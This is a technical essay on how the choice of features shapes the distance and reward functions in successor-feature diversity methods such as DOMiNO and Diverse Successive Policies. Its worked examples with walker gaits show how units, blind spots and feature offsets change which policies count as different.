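# How the choice of features defines diversity in successor-feature methods

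## What successor-feature diversity methods optimise

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to make these rewards as high as possible. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms search for a single best way of behaving, but a smaller group searches for a set of behaviours that all do well on the task and differ from one another. Some methods in this group measure the difference using successor features, which are long-run averages or sums of numbers that the agent records at every step.

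A common test case is the walker, a simulated two-legged body in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of physics tasks for testing such algorithms. In one task the walker earns reward only for standing, and many postures earn nearly the full reward. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) shows a set of ten behaviours that includes standing on both legs, standing on one leg with the other lifted forward or back, standing with the legs spread, and stamping. An ordinary algorithm returns one of these. Even when the researchers trained ten behaviours on the standing reward alone, they got the same one repeatedly.

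The other behaviours have practical uses. If a motor in the left leg fails, a behaviour that stands on the right leg may still work, and the user can find it by trying each member of the set. A set can also help engineers who are designing a reward. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, point out that an engineer who trains a robot to walk usually does not know beforehand which reward will produce the desired gait. The engineer trains the robot, looks at the result, adjusts the reward and trains again. If each run produced several gaits, the engineer could choose among them each time.

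### States, policies and occupancy

A state, s, describes the environment at one moment. For the walker, it contains the positions and velocities of the joints. An action, a, is what the agent does next, here the forces it applies at those joints. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, in each state. After every step, the environment returns a reward, r(s, a). The task's reward is called the extrinsic reward to distinguish it from the second reward that diversity methods add.

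A policy's value summarises its stream of rewards as one score, usually in one of two ways. The average form is the mean reward per step over a very long run. The discounted form multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below one (0.99 in the DOMiNO experiments), and sums the results, so early rewards count for more. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) also multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ, which makes it a weighted average and puts both forms on the same scale.

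Either score depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, d, which records how often the policy visits each state-action pair in the long run. The entries of d sum to one, and in the discounted form early visits carry more weight. The value of a policy is then

value = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a),

with the sum running over all state-action pairs. If the walker is upright 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and on the floor otherwise, for a reward of 0, its average value is 0.9. The occupancy measure also determines the policy, at least in the states that the policy visits: dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a there.

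### Features and successor features

The walker has far too many states to count visits to each one in a table, so the methods record a few numbers at each step instead. These numbers are the features, and together they form the vector φ(s, a). A feature might be a joint angle, the speed of the body, or a 1 whenever the left foot is on the ground. The function φ from state-action pairs to these vectors is called the feature map.

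Much of the literature calls features cumulants, a term from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) uses it for any signal that assigns a number to a transition from one state to the next. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives examples such as whether a loud bang has just occurred or whether a tree is visible. The name fits because an algorithm can accumulate such a signal over time exactly as it accumulates reward. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) treats reward as one cumulant among many.

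Successor features, ψ, are what a policy accumulates. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced them in discounted form:

ψ(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁ + γ φₜ₊₂ + γ² φₜ₊₃ + …].

Successor features, ψ(s, a), are the expected discounted sums of each feature in φ when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = w·φ, then the policy's value is w·ψ, so an agent that knows ψ can evaluate its policy on a new task by swapping in new weights. Successor features were introduced for this purpose, not for diversity. ψ obeys the same recursive equation as a value function, with features in place of rewards, so in principle any standard method for learning values can learn it.

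The diversity methods mostly use the average form,

ψ = Σ φ(s, a) d(s, a),

which is a single vector for the whole policy and does not depend on where the agent starts. If a feature equals 1 whenever the left foot touches the ground, the matching entry of ψ is the fraction of time that the foot spends there. In the extreme case, where the feature map has a separate entry for every state-action pair, equal to 1 during a visit and 0 otherwise, ψ is the occupancy measure itself.

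Without the factor of 1 − γ, a discounted sum at γ = 0.99 is on the order of 100 times larger than an average, and so are distances computed from it. In 2021 Zahavy and colleagues found that the discounted form put too much emphasis on the start of each trajectory and gave less diversity over the rest, but in the DOMiNO experiments the choice of form made no significant difference.

### Turning distance into a reward

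The feature distance between two policies is the Euclidean distance between their successor features, ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm cannot maximise this distance directly, because the algorithm needs a reward at each step. Unlike value, the distance is not linear in the occupancy measure, so it cannot be written as a sum of fixed per-step rewards.

For example, suppose there is a single feature, and the reference policy's average for it is 0.5. Policy A averages 0.3 and policy B averages 0.7, so each has a squared distance of 0.04 from the reference. A policy whose occupancy measure is an even mixture of A's and B's averages 0.5, so its distance is zero. Under any fixed reward, the mixture's value would be halfway between the values of A and B, so if A and B both had a value of 0.04, the mixture would too.

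Calculus offers a way round. Suppose that policy 1 visits some pair (s, a) slightly more often. Its successor features then shift a little towards φ(s, a), and the derivative of half the squared distance, ½‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖², with respect to d₁(s, a) is

φ(s, a)·(ψ₁ − ψ₂).

The derivative gives one number for each state-action pair, so it can serve as a reward. Training the agent on this reward changes ψ₁ and therefore the derivative, so after a while the method recomputes the reward. The method can use an unmodified reinforcement-learning algorithm, provided that the algorithm can handle a reward that keeps changing.

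The theory behind this step covers a wider class of problems. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues describe a two-player game. One player sets the reward from the gradient of the objective at the average of the occupancy measures so far, and the other runs ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. They prove that when minimising a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) objective, the average occupancy measure converges to the best one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds if both players use suitable algorithms. They also prove that no fixed reward is sufficient for some convex objectives, because every fixed reward has an optimal policy without randomness, while some goals, such as spreading visits as evenly as possible, can require a random policy.

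The convergence proof does not cover diversity objectives. It applies to convex problems, such as the form of imitation learning that pulls a policy's successor features towards those of an expert. Pushing policies apart means maximising a convex function rather than minimising one, so training may stop at a local optimum, with a set of policies that is less spread out than the best available. The DOMiNO paper acknowledges this and justifies using the same method by how well it works in practice.

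### Diverse Successive Policies

Diverse Successive Policies, the algorithm that Zahavy and colleagues proposed in 2021, builds its set one policy at a time.

1. Train the first policy on the extrinsic reward alone. Record its value, v*, and its successor features.
2. Compute a diversity reward from the successor features of the policies already in the set.
3. Train a new policy to maximise that diversity reward, on condition that its extrinsic value is at least αv*.
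4. Run the new policy, average its features to estimate its ψ, add it to the set, and go back to step 2.

In the main experiments, this continued until the set had eight policies, each trained for a million environment steps. Policies already in the set stay fixed, so the diversity reward doesn't change while a new policy trains. It changes only when a policy is added to the set.

With one earlier policy in the set, the diversity reward is −ψ₁·φ(s, a). This penalises a new policy for showing each feature in proportion to how much the earlier policy shows it. For a larger set, the paper offers two versions. The "average" version uses the negative mean of the earlier successor features as weights. Its weakness is that two earlier policies with opposite successor features cancel out and have no effect on the reward. The "min" version computes −ψₖ·φ(s, a) for every earlier policy k and uses the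 smallest value as the reward, so the reward at each step depends on the closest earlier policy. The algorithm rescales and bounds the reward from either version before using it.

Both versions penalise the inner product of the new and old successor features, which is not a distance. The paper describes this as minimising their correlation. If the features are never negative, as the paper's definitions assume, the easiest way to lower the inner product is to keep every feature near zero, so the results depend on what zero represents for each feature.

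Explicit rewards of this kind were proposed out of dissatisfaction with two indirect approaches. Eysenbach and colleagues' DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need") rewards a policy for visiting states from which an observer could guess which policy is running. Zahavy and colleagues show that this, too, means maximising a convex function, so optimisation can stop at a local maximum. The second approach looks for a set of policies that does well under the worst possible reward, but they show that a single randomised policy can already achieve the best possible score on this objective. The second criticism seems more damaging, because the first also applies to DOMiNO's distance objective.

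### DOMiNO

DOMiNO (Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality) trains all n policies together. A single neural network represents them and takes the policy's number as an extra input. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a number at random and follows that policy until the episode ends. The agent keeps a running average of the features observed under each policy and uses that average as ψᵢ.

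The objective adds up, over the set, each policy's squared distance to its nearest neighbour:

maximise ½ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖², with j ≠ i.

Using the nearest neighbour instead of the mean distance matters, because a set could otherwise score well by forming two tight clusters a long way apart. The diversity reward for policy i is

φ(s, a)·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ), where j is the policy nearest to i.

This is the derivative from the two-policy case, with the nearest policy as the second policy. It covers only policy i's own term in the sum. If policy i is also the nearest neighbour of a third policy, the full derivative would include a term pushing it away from that policy too, which DOMiNO leaves out. The reward changes throughout training because every ψ moves and the nearest neighbour can change.

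The weights are a difference, so adding a constant to a feature shifts the reward by the same amount at every step and does not change the agent's long-run preferences. The inner-product reward of Diverse Successive Policies lacks this property.

### The optimality ratio and its multiplier

If the walker were trained on the diversity reward alone, it would soon stop standing. Both algorithms prevent this by requiring every policy to reach a set fraction of the best achievable extrinsic value, called the optimality ratio, α. If α is 0.9 and the best value is 0.95 per step, each policy must average at least 0.855 per step. A lower α leaves more room for different behaviour.

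The best achievable value is unknown in advance, so DOMiNO estimates it using the current value of the first policy in the set, which receives only extrinsic reward. "90% optimal" therefore means 90% of that policy's value, which can be well below 90% of the true optimum if the policy trained badly. The ratio also works only when values are positive. If the best value were −100, a ratio of 0.9 would require a value of at least −90, which no policy could reach.

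A Lagrange multiplier, μ, enforces the condition. It is an adjustable weight, one per policy, that the algorithm updates alongside the policies. The agent trains on

σ(μ) × extrinsic reward + (1 − σ(μ)) × diversity reward,

where σ is a function that squeezes μ into the range from 0 to 1. When a policy falls short of its required value, μ rises and the extrinsic reward takes a larger share. When the policy has value to spare, μ falls and the diversity reward takes over. (One sentence in the 2021 paper gives this the wrong way round; its formulas agree with the description here.)

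A fixed weighting does not solve the same problem as the constrained version. Even fixing the weight at the multiplier's ideal value would not, in general, recover the right policies, because the weight has to keep adjusting to what the policy does. When policies can differ only by doing the task badly, Zahavy and colleagues note, the constrained version returns good policies that are not diverse, whereas a fixed weighting may alternate between task performance and diversity and produce nothing useful.

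### A target distance

The repulsive reward has no natural stopping point: policies go on separating for as long as the extrinsic constraint allows. DOMiNO's second objective adds one. It borrows from the Van der Waals forces between atoms, which repel at short range and attract at long range. Write ℓᵢ for the distance from policy i to its nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ for the distance that the user wants. The objective becomes

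maximise Σᵢ (0.5 ℓᵢ² − 0.2 ℓᵢ⁵/ℓ₀³),

and differentiating it gives the diversity reward

(1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³) × φ(s, a)·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ).

The first factor is positive when the policies are closer than ℓ₀, zero at ℓ₀, and negative beyond it, where the reward pulls them back together. The second factor is the repulsive reward from before. The coefficients 0.5 and 0.2 simplify the derivative. Other powers would also work, provided the attractive term has the higher one.

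Later work has applied the reward beyond the walker. In *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023) combined it with several value constraints, each with its own reward, and transferred the resulting policies to a real four-legged robot. *Dual-Force* (2025) applies it to learning from recorded data and replaces the extrinsic constraint with a requirement to imitate an expert.

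### One step in numbers

Suppose the walker has two features. The first equals 1 whenever the left foot is on the ground, and the second equals 1 whenever the right foot is. Policy 1 has ψ₁ = (0.8, 0.2), so the left foot is on the ground 80% of the time and the right foot 20%. Policy 2 has ψ₂ = (0.5, 0.4). These are the only policies, so each is the other's nearest neighbour.

Policy 1's repulsive reward uses the difference ψ₁ − ψ₂ = (0.3, −0.2) as its weights. A step with only the left foot down earns 0.3, a step with only the right foot down earns −0.2, and a step with both down earns 0.1. Policy 2 has the same weights with the signs reversed. Each policy therefore gets reward for increasing the existing differences between them.

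The distance is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36. With a target of ℓ₀ = 0.5, the Van der Waals factor is 1 − (0.36/0.5)³, or about 0.625, so the left-foot step now earns about 0.19. If σ(μ) stands at 0.5 and the extrinsic reward for that step is 0.9, the agent trains on a total of about 0.54. (DOMiNO's published code also divides the diversity reward by the number of features, which changes its size relative to the extrinsic reward but not its direction.)

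If training moves policy 1 to (0.9, 0.1) and policy 2 does not move, the difference becomes (0.4, −0.3), the distance is exactly 0.5, and the diversity reward becomes zero. If the user had set ℓ₀ to 0.25 at the outset, the initial factor would have been about −2 and the initial weights (−0.6, 0.4), which draw policy 1 towards policy 2.

In the same situation, with policy 2 already in the set, Diverse Successive Policies would instead give a new policy weights of (−0.5, −0.4) before rescaling. These weights penalise contact by either foot, so the best step for diversity is one with both feet in the air.

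### Where the features come from

The feature map φ defines ψ, and through ψ it defines the distance, the nearest neighbour, both diversity rewards and the units of ℓ₀, but neither algorithm includes a step for choosing it. Barreto and colleagues had already observed that successor features in general require φ to be either given or learned. In the Control Suite experiments, φ consisted of the joint positions and velocities that the environment happens to return, except in one test with learned features. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) describes a related method in which φ can be any function of state and action, with foot contacts as one example. It leaves the user to pick features that suit "the type of diversity desired".

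## How the feature map decides which differences count

Zahavy and colleagues list DOMiNO's dependence on the environment's features among its limitations, and they warn that the choice of features can have a huge effect on the behaviour that the agent learns. A small invented example shows exactly how the dependence works. Take three policies for the walker:

- A walks at 1.0 m/s with its feet alternating.
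- B hops along at 1.0 m/s on both feet.
- A′ walks as A does, but at 1.6 m/s.

Under all three policies, each foot is on the ground half the time. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the walks have exactly one foot down at every step, and that the hop has both feet down for half its steps and neither down for the other half. (In a real walk, both feet touch the ground briefly between strides.) Many people would call A and A′ the same gait at two speeds, and B a different gait.

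### The table of similarities

Suppose the environment has a finite number of state-action pairs. Stack their feature vectors into a matrix Φ, with one row for each pair and one column for each feature. The successor features in average form are then ψ = Φᵀd, since each entry of ψ is the average of one column, weighted by how often the policy visits each row. The next two lines follow from that definition and do not come from a published source:

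ψᵢ − ψⱼ = Φᵀ(dᵢ − dⱼ)

‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² = (dᵢ − dⱼ)ᵀ ΦΦᵀ (dᵢ − dⱼ).

The matrix ΦΦᵀ has one row and one column for every state-action pair. The entry for pairs x and y is the inner product φ(x)·φ(y), which measures how similar the two are. Everything else in the formula comes from the policies, so the features affect the distance only through this matrix. If two feature maps produce the same matrix, they give the same distance between any two policies.

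The squared feature distance between policies i and j expands into three terms. The first is the average similarity between two steps drawn at random from policy i, and the second is the same quantity for policy j. The third, which is subtracted from their sum, is twice the average similarity between a step from i and a step from j. The distance is large when a policy's steps resemble one another more than they resemble the other policy's steps.

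Statisticians call this quantity the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between probability distributions. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) defines it as the distance between the average features of two distributions and applies it to the occupancy measures of policies. *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (2023) expresses it through similarities within and across distributions. A function called a kernel computes these similarities. Here it is a linear kernel, the inner product of two feature vectors.

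For the walker, start with the left and right foot-contact features from the earlier worked example. If we ignore everything except foot contact, there are four kinds of step, and their similarities are:

| | Left only | Right only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy A divides its time equally between "left only" and "right only", so two random steps from A have an average similarity of 0.5. Policy B divides its time equally between "both" and "neither". Two random steps from B have a similarity of 2 when both feet are down in both steps, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so their average similarity is 0.5. A random step from A and one from B also have an average similarity of 0.5. The squared distance between the policies is therefore 0.5 + 0.5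 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

### Blind spots

The walk and the hop have different contact patterns at every step, but their feature distance is zero. The distance from A to A′ is also zero, because neither feature depends on speed.

Adding a third feature that equals 1 when both feet are down changes only one entry in the table, raising the similarity of "both" with itself from 2 to 3. The average similarity within B rises to 0.75, the squared distance between A and B becomes 0.25, and the distance becomes 0.5. The distance between A and A′ is still zero.

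Two policies are at distance zero whenever Φᵀ(dᵢ − dⱼ) = 0. The entries of an occupancy measure sum to one, so with four contact patterns, two occupancy measures can differ in three independent directions. Two features can capture at most two of them. The remaining direction shifts equal amounts of probability from "left only" and "right only" to "both" and "neither", which is how A and B differ. The third feature captures that direction, so any two policies with different occupancy measures over the contact patterns are then a nonzero distance apart.

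Realistic problems are much less favourable. The largest task in the DOMiNO experiments, a simulated dog, has 223 observations per step, but the dog's possible states form a continuum. Physics rules out many differences in occupancy, since no policy can make the dog float. Even so, a great many pairs of policies can move the dog differently yet have the same successor features, which are only 223 averages.

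Features that miss a difference between policies affect training as well as measurement. When two policies have equal successor features, DOMiNO's diversity reward, φ·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ), is zero at every step. With only the left and right contact features, an agent that had found both the walk and the hop would get no diversity reward for keeping them different, and the diversity score would not change if the hop gradually turned into a second walk.

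*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents RePPO, which also trains a group of policies with a repulsive reward. Its locomotion benchmark describes each policy by the fraction of time that each foot touches the ground, which for two-legged bodies gives exactly the two features above. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis note that researchers usually rely on foot contact to tell walking, jumping and hopping apart. This often works, presumably because the share of time spent in the air tends to differ between hopping and walking. But the gaits are then separated by total contact time, and the descriptor contains no information about whether the feet move together.

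RePPO's experiments with language models show a similar effect outside robotics. The researchers trained groups of five models to solve mathematics problems and described each model by four properties of its correct solutions: the share of Python code, how often it explicitly checked its work, the share of mathematical typesetting, and the use of headings and lists. The effective number of distinct behaviours, measured on the same four properties, rose from about 1.0 to 1.9 for one base model and to 2.6 for another, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were mostly in presentation rather than strategy, and that the method "diversifies whatever these descriptors measure". Two solutions with different mathematical ideas but the same layout would count as identical.

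Some kernels have no exact blind spots. Statisticians call a kernel characteristic if the discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The Gaussian kernel, under which similarity falls off smoothly with distance, is characteristic, while *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives linear kernels as an example of the other sort. (One-hot features also avoid blind spots, though whether that makes them a neutral choice is a separate question.)

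A characteristic kernel still gives some differences far more weight than others. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) shows that, for a broad class of such kernels, substantially different distributions can be arbitrarily close together if their differences are fine-grained enough. With a limited number of samples, a very small distance is hard to tell from zero. The user of a Gaussian kernel also has to set its width, which determines how close two state-action pairs must be to count as similar. I therefore expect a characteristic kernel to give a small weight to many differences that other feature maps would miss entirely, which is an improvement, but the user still has to choose which differences count most.

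### Units and copies

The walker still lacks a feature for speed. Adding one separates A from A′, but by how much depends on the unit:

| Features | A to B | A to A′ | B to A′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right contact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus "both feet down" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plus speed in m/s | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Plus speed in km/h instead | 0.5 | 2.16 | 2.22 |
| Plus speed divided by 3 m/s instead | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.54 |

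The two walks are further apart than the walk and the hop when the user measures speed in metres per second, but the order reverses if the user divides speed by 3 m/s, perhaps because that is the walker's top speed. The policies are the same in every row. The two distances are equal when the divisor is 1.2 m/s, and with any larger divisor the hop is further from A than the other walk is.

This is because the squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, and each term is the squared difference between the two averages. Multiplying a feature by c multiplies its term by c². Changing the unit of speed from metres per second to kilometres per hour multiplies the feature by 3.6 and its term by about 13.

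The unit of speed also changes what the agent learns, because it can change which policy is the nearest neighbour. With speed in metres per second, A's nearest neighbour is B, and A's diversity reward has a weight of −0.5 on "both feet down" and zero on everything else, so A is rewarded for not hopping. With speed divided by 3 m/s, the nearest neighbour is A′, and the only non-zero weight is −0.2 on speed, so A is rewarded for slowing down.

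A target distance has the same problem, since ℓ₀ is in feature units. Suppose the set contains only the two walks and the user sets ℓ₀ to 1, a value that Zahavy and colleagues used for the standing walker. With speed in metres per second, the Van der Waals factor, 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, is 0.78, so the reward pushes the two speeds apart. With speed in kilometres per hour, the factor is about −9, so the reward pulls them together. The diversity-reward function in DOMiNO's published code does not rescale the features, so any rescaling has to happen beforehand.

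Duplicating a feature has much the same effect as rescaling it, because k copies make its squared difference appear k times in the sum, which is equivalent to multiplying the original feature by √k. If speed is divided by 3 m/s, the distance from A to A′ is 0.49 with six copies of speed, and a seventh raises it to 0.53, above the distance from A to B.

A part of the body or an aspect of the movement gains weight in the distance when more observations describe it, whether or not anybody intended this. Suppose the features include the forward velocities of the torso, both thighs, both shins and both feet. These velocities differ from moment to moment, but the parts of a body travel together, so over a long run their averages are the same. In the distance, they are therefore seven copies of one feature.

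(Useless features have a milder effect. A feature that is always 1 adds nothing to any distance. But DOMiNO's code divides the diversity reward by the number of features, so adding such a feature to a set of three reduces the diversity reward by a quarter relative to the task reward.)

Putting every feature on a common scale removes the arbitrary difference between metres per second and kilometres per hour, but the distances still depend on which scale is chosen. Dividing by the walker's top speed of 3 m/s gives a distance of 0.2 between the two walks. Rescaling the range of speeds observed in this set, 1.0 to 1.6 m/s, to 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1.0. Both normalisations are reasonable, but they rank A′ and B differently by how much each differs from A.

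RePPO goes further than most methods here. It standardises the learning signal for each feature, so that a feature's influence on the update does not depend on its numerical scale. It also measures distances on a transformed scale that stretches differences near the ends of the range. By my calculation, a rise in foot contact from 90% to 95% of the time counts almost four times as much on that scale as a rise from 50% to 55%. That may be sensible, since a foot that almost never leaves the ground is unusual, but using this scale is still a decision about which differences matter.

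### Rotations and offsets

Some changes to the features, such as rotation, do not affect the distance. A rotation replaces the features with an equal number of linear combinations of them, chosen to preserve the lengths of feature vectors and the angles between them. In matrix form, Φ becomes ΦQ, where QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so the table of similarities becomes ΦQQᵀΦᵀ, which equals ΦΦᵀ.

For example, B and A′ differ by 0.5 in "both feet down" and by −0.2 in speed divided by 3 m/s. Replace those two features with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The policies now differ by about 0.21 in one blend and 0.49 in the other, and the distance is still 0.54. Neither blend has a natural name. The names of the features, and the fact that a person can interpret each one separately, therefore have no bearing on the distance. (This holds for the Euclidean distance. A method that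 rescales each feature separately, as RePPO does, can give different results after a rotation.)

The division by √2 is necessary. Without it, both blends would be larger by a factor of √2, which is a change of units.

Adding a constant to a feature does not change the distance either. It changes the entries in the similarity table, but these changes cancel because both occupancy measures sum to one.

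Under the −ψ·φ reward of Diverse Successive Policies, however, a constant can determine the outcome. Suppose the set so far contains only A, and the features are left contact, right contact and "both feet down". A's successor features are (0.5, 0.5, 0). A new policy that copies A earns −0.5 per step on average. One that hops like B earns the same, because A never has both feet down and the third feature therefore has zero weight. The reward therefore doesn't favor the hop over a copy of the walk.

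Reversing the third feature, so that it equals 1 unless both feet are down, changes A's successor features to (0.5, 0.5, 1). A copy of A then earns −1.5 and the hop earns −1.0, so the hop is better. The feature carries the same information as before, and DOMiNO's distance between the walk and the hop is 0.5 either way. Reversing the feature changes its sign and adds 1. The sign change doesn't affect any inner product, so the added constant causes the whole effect.

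The rescaling that Zahavy and colleagues apply to this reward does not fix the problem. Its first part adds the squared length of ψ to the reward and then divides the sum by that squared length. This gives 0 for both the copy and the hop under the original feature, but 0 for the copy and 0.33 for the hop under the reversed one.

The definitions assume features between 0 and 1, and both versions of the contact feature satisfy that. For a feature that can be negative, such as velocity, the choice of zero point can reverse which policies the reward favours. If policy A averages 1.0 m/s, the reward favours slower policies, but if the user records speed relative to 1.3 m/s, A's average becomes −0.3 m/s and the reward favours faster ones.

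### What the averages leave out

The walk and the hop at first had the same feature averages because the features described each foot separately. The averages of "left foot down" and "right foot down" do not determine how often both feet are down at once. "Both feet down" is the product of these two features, and including such products as extra features is a general way to capture coordination.

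A different kernel can add the products automatically. According to *Semi-Parametric Uncertainty Bounds for Binary Classification* (2019), the discrepancy under a polynomial kernel of degree d is zero exactly when the first d moments of the two distributions agree. The first moment is the mean, so a linear kernel compares only means. Degree two adds the averages of squares and products. With left and right contact as the inputs, the standard degree-two kernel, (1 + φ·φ′)², gives a distance of 0.71 between the walk and the hop. This is larger than the 0.5 from the hand-written feature because the kernel gives products an extra weight of √2. The number of terms also grows quickly, reaching 24,976 squares and products for the dog's 223 observations.

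Including the square of a feature distinguishes behaviors that have the same average but vary by different amounts. A walker that moves steadily at 1.0 m/s and one that alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s have the same average speed, but their average squared speeds are 1.0 and 1.25 m²/s².

Joint velocities are a more serious case, because the Control Suite experiments for both algorithms used them as features. A knee's average velocity over an episode is its net change in angle divided by the length of the episode. Because a knee can bend only so far, this average approaches zero under any policy as the episode gets longer, so a knee that swings vigorously has the same long-run average velocity as one that never moves. Under the average form of successor features, the velocities of such joints should therefore contribute almost nothing to the distance, and the differences between policies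 must come mainly from average positions and the movement of the body as a whole. Averaging the joint's absolute velocity instead would avoid this.

The features can also miss differences in rhythm. Suppose a fourth policy walks at 1.0 m/s with short, quick steps, while A takes long, slow ones. Both have one foot down at all times, and they match on left contact, right contact, "both feet down" and speed. To separate them, the user could add a feature that equals 1 only when a foot lands, so that its average is the number of landings per simulation step.

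The occupancy measure determines the policy, so it also determines the rhythm, provided that the state includes all the relevant positions and velocities. Φ loses information about the rhythm when it reduces the occupancy measure to a few averages.

Researchers have long described gaits in this way. One behaviour descriptor in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) is the force that each leg of a six-legged robot applies to the ground, averaged over five seconds of simulated movement and divided by a maximum of 10 newtons. If two gaits apply the same average force through each leg, they get the same six numbers even if they lift the legs in a different order. Some of the paper's other descriptors average the angle of a lower leg only over the time that leg touches the ground. These are ratios of two averages (total angle during contact, divided by total contact time), and no fixed per-step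 feature has such a ratio as its average, so they do not fit the form that DOMiNO and RePPO require.

An alternative is to compare whole trajectories. *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* (Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2019) joins the states and actions from the first N steps of a run into one vector and applies a Gaussian kernel to pairs of these vectors. Its motivating example is a choice between several small doses of a drug and a single large one. The average dose could be the same under both treatments, but the sequences differ.

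Comparing sequences can cause the opposite error. The vectors are compared step by step, so a walk that starts on the left foot looks different from the same walk started on the right foot, although most users would count them as one gait. The user also still chooses the features, now for trajectories, through a function g that selects whether the comparison includes states, actions or both.

### Distance as a gap in value

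Feature distance has a second interpretation, in terms of rewards. Since a policy's value under the reward w·φ is w·ψ, the gap in value between two policies is w·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gap is at most ‖w‖ × ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖, and it reaches that limit when w points in the same direction as ψᵢ − ψⱼ. Therefore

‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖ = max w·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ), over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

The feature distance between two policies is the largest gap in their values under any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, where the weight vector has length at most 1.

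Both halves of this interpretation have precedents. Sriperumbudur and colleagues discuss a family of distances between distributions, each defined as the largest difference in expectation over some class of functions. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, study rewards w·φ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. They point out that limiting the length of w loses no generality in their problem, since multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best. The limit is important for a distance, however, because the difference in expectation grows in proportion to the length of w.

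This is why units matter so much. With speed in metres per second, the largest gap between A and A′ is 0.6, which comes from a reward of 1 for each metre per second. With speed in kilometres per hour, the same limit on w allows a reward of 1 for each kilometre per hour, or 3.6 for each metre per second, while the limit on rewards for foot contact stays the same. By choosing the unit, the user decides how strongly the rewards under consideration can depend on speed compared with contact.

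Blind spots arise when no weighted sum of the features gives a reward that distinguishes two behaviors. Suppose the walker is carrying something fragile and should keep at least one foot on the ground. A reward of 1 for doing so gives the walk a value of 1 and the hop a value of 0.5. If the features are left contact, right contact and "both feet down", this reward is the first plus the second minus the third, so it belongs to the family once its weights are scaled down to length 1. If the features are only left and right contact, no weighted sum produces this reward, and every reward in the family gives the walk and the hop the same value.

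If the class of rewards is widened to include any reward between −1 and 1, the distance becomes the total variation distance, one of the examples that Sriperumbudur and colleagues list. The walk and the hop, which had a distance of zero under the two contact features, now have a distance of 2, the maximum possible. A reward of 1 for every step with exactly one foot down and −1 for every other step produces this gap.

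Under this interpretation, small distances between policies are more informative than large ones. If two policies are within 0.05 of each other, no reward in the family separates their values by more than 0.05. If the family contains the tasks the user cares about, the two policies are interchangeable on those tasks, apart from errors in estimating ψ. A large distance guarantees only that some reward in the family separates the policies. In the DOMiNO paper, Zahavy and colleagues give this as a reason to want diversity, because some members of a diverse set will do better than others on some later tasks. But the reward that produces the gap might be one nobody would use, such as a bonus for bending the left knee slightly more.

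Dividing ψᵢ − ψⱼ by its length gives the direction of the gap, whose components are the weights of the reward that separates the two policies most. For the hop and the faster walk, with speed in metres per second, the weights are about 0.64 on "both feet down" and −0.77 on speed. DOMiNO's repulsive reward is this reward multiplied by the current distance, so each policy trains on the task in the family at which it already outperforms its nearest neighbour by the most.

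## Choosing the features by hand

Someone who writes features by hand has to decide which quantities to record, in which frame of reference, and at what scale. These choices differ considerably between published systems, sometimes even when the systems use the same simulated body and task reward.

### Which quantities enter

The easiest option is to use what the simulator already returns. Both Diverse Successive Policies and DOMiNO used the positions and velocities of the joints in the Control Suite. With an optimality ratio of 0.9, both algorithms found the walker's standing styles described earlier. When the task was walking, Diverse Successive Policies produced one walker that kept a leg lifted, one with high knees, and one that brought its heels up to its bottom (Zahavy et al., 2021). Across standing and walking, all but one of the policies met the 90% requirement.

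They also tested a simulated dog. Without a diversity reward, the dog stood on four legs under every policy. With a diversity reward, it learned several ways of standing on three legs and still earned a high reward. DOMiNO later produced ten standing and ten walking policies for the dog. The paper shows these policies in pictures and describes them only as different gaits.

The styles that the papers describe are mostly differences in posture, as expected, since joint velocities average out to almost nothing. Raising a knee changes the average joint positions, but changing the order in which the legs move may not. For example, a dog that trots (moving diagonal pairs of legs together) could have nearly the same average joint positions as one that paces (moving the legs on one side together).

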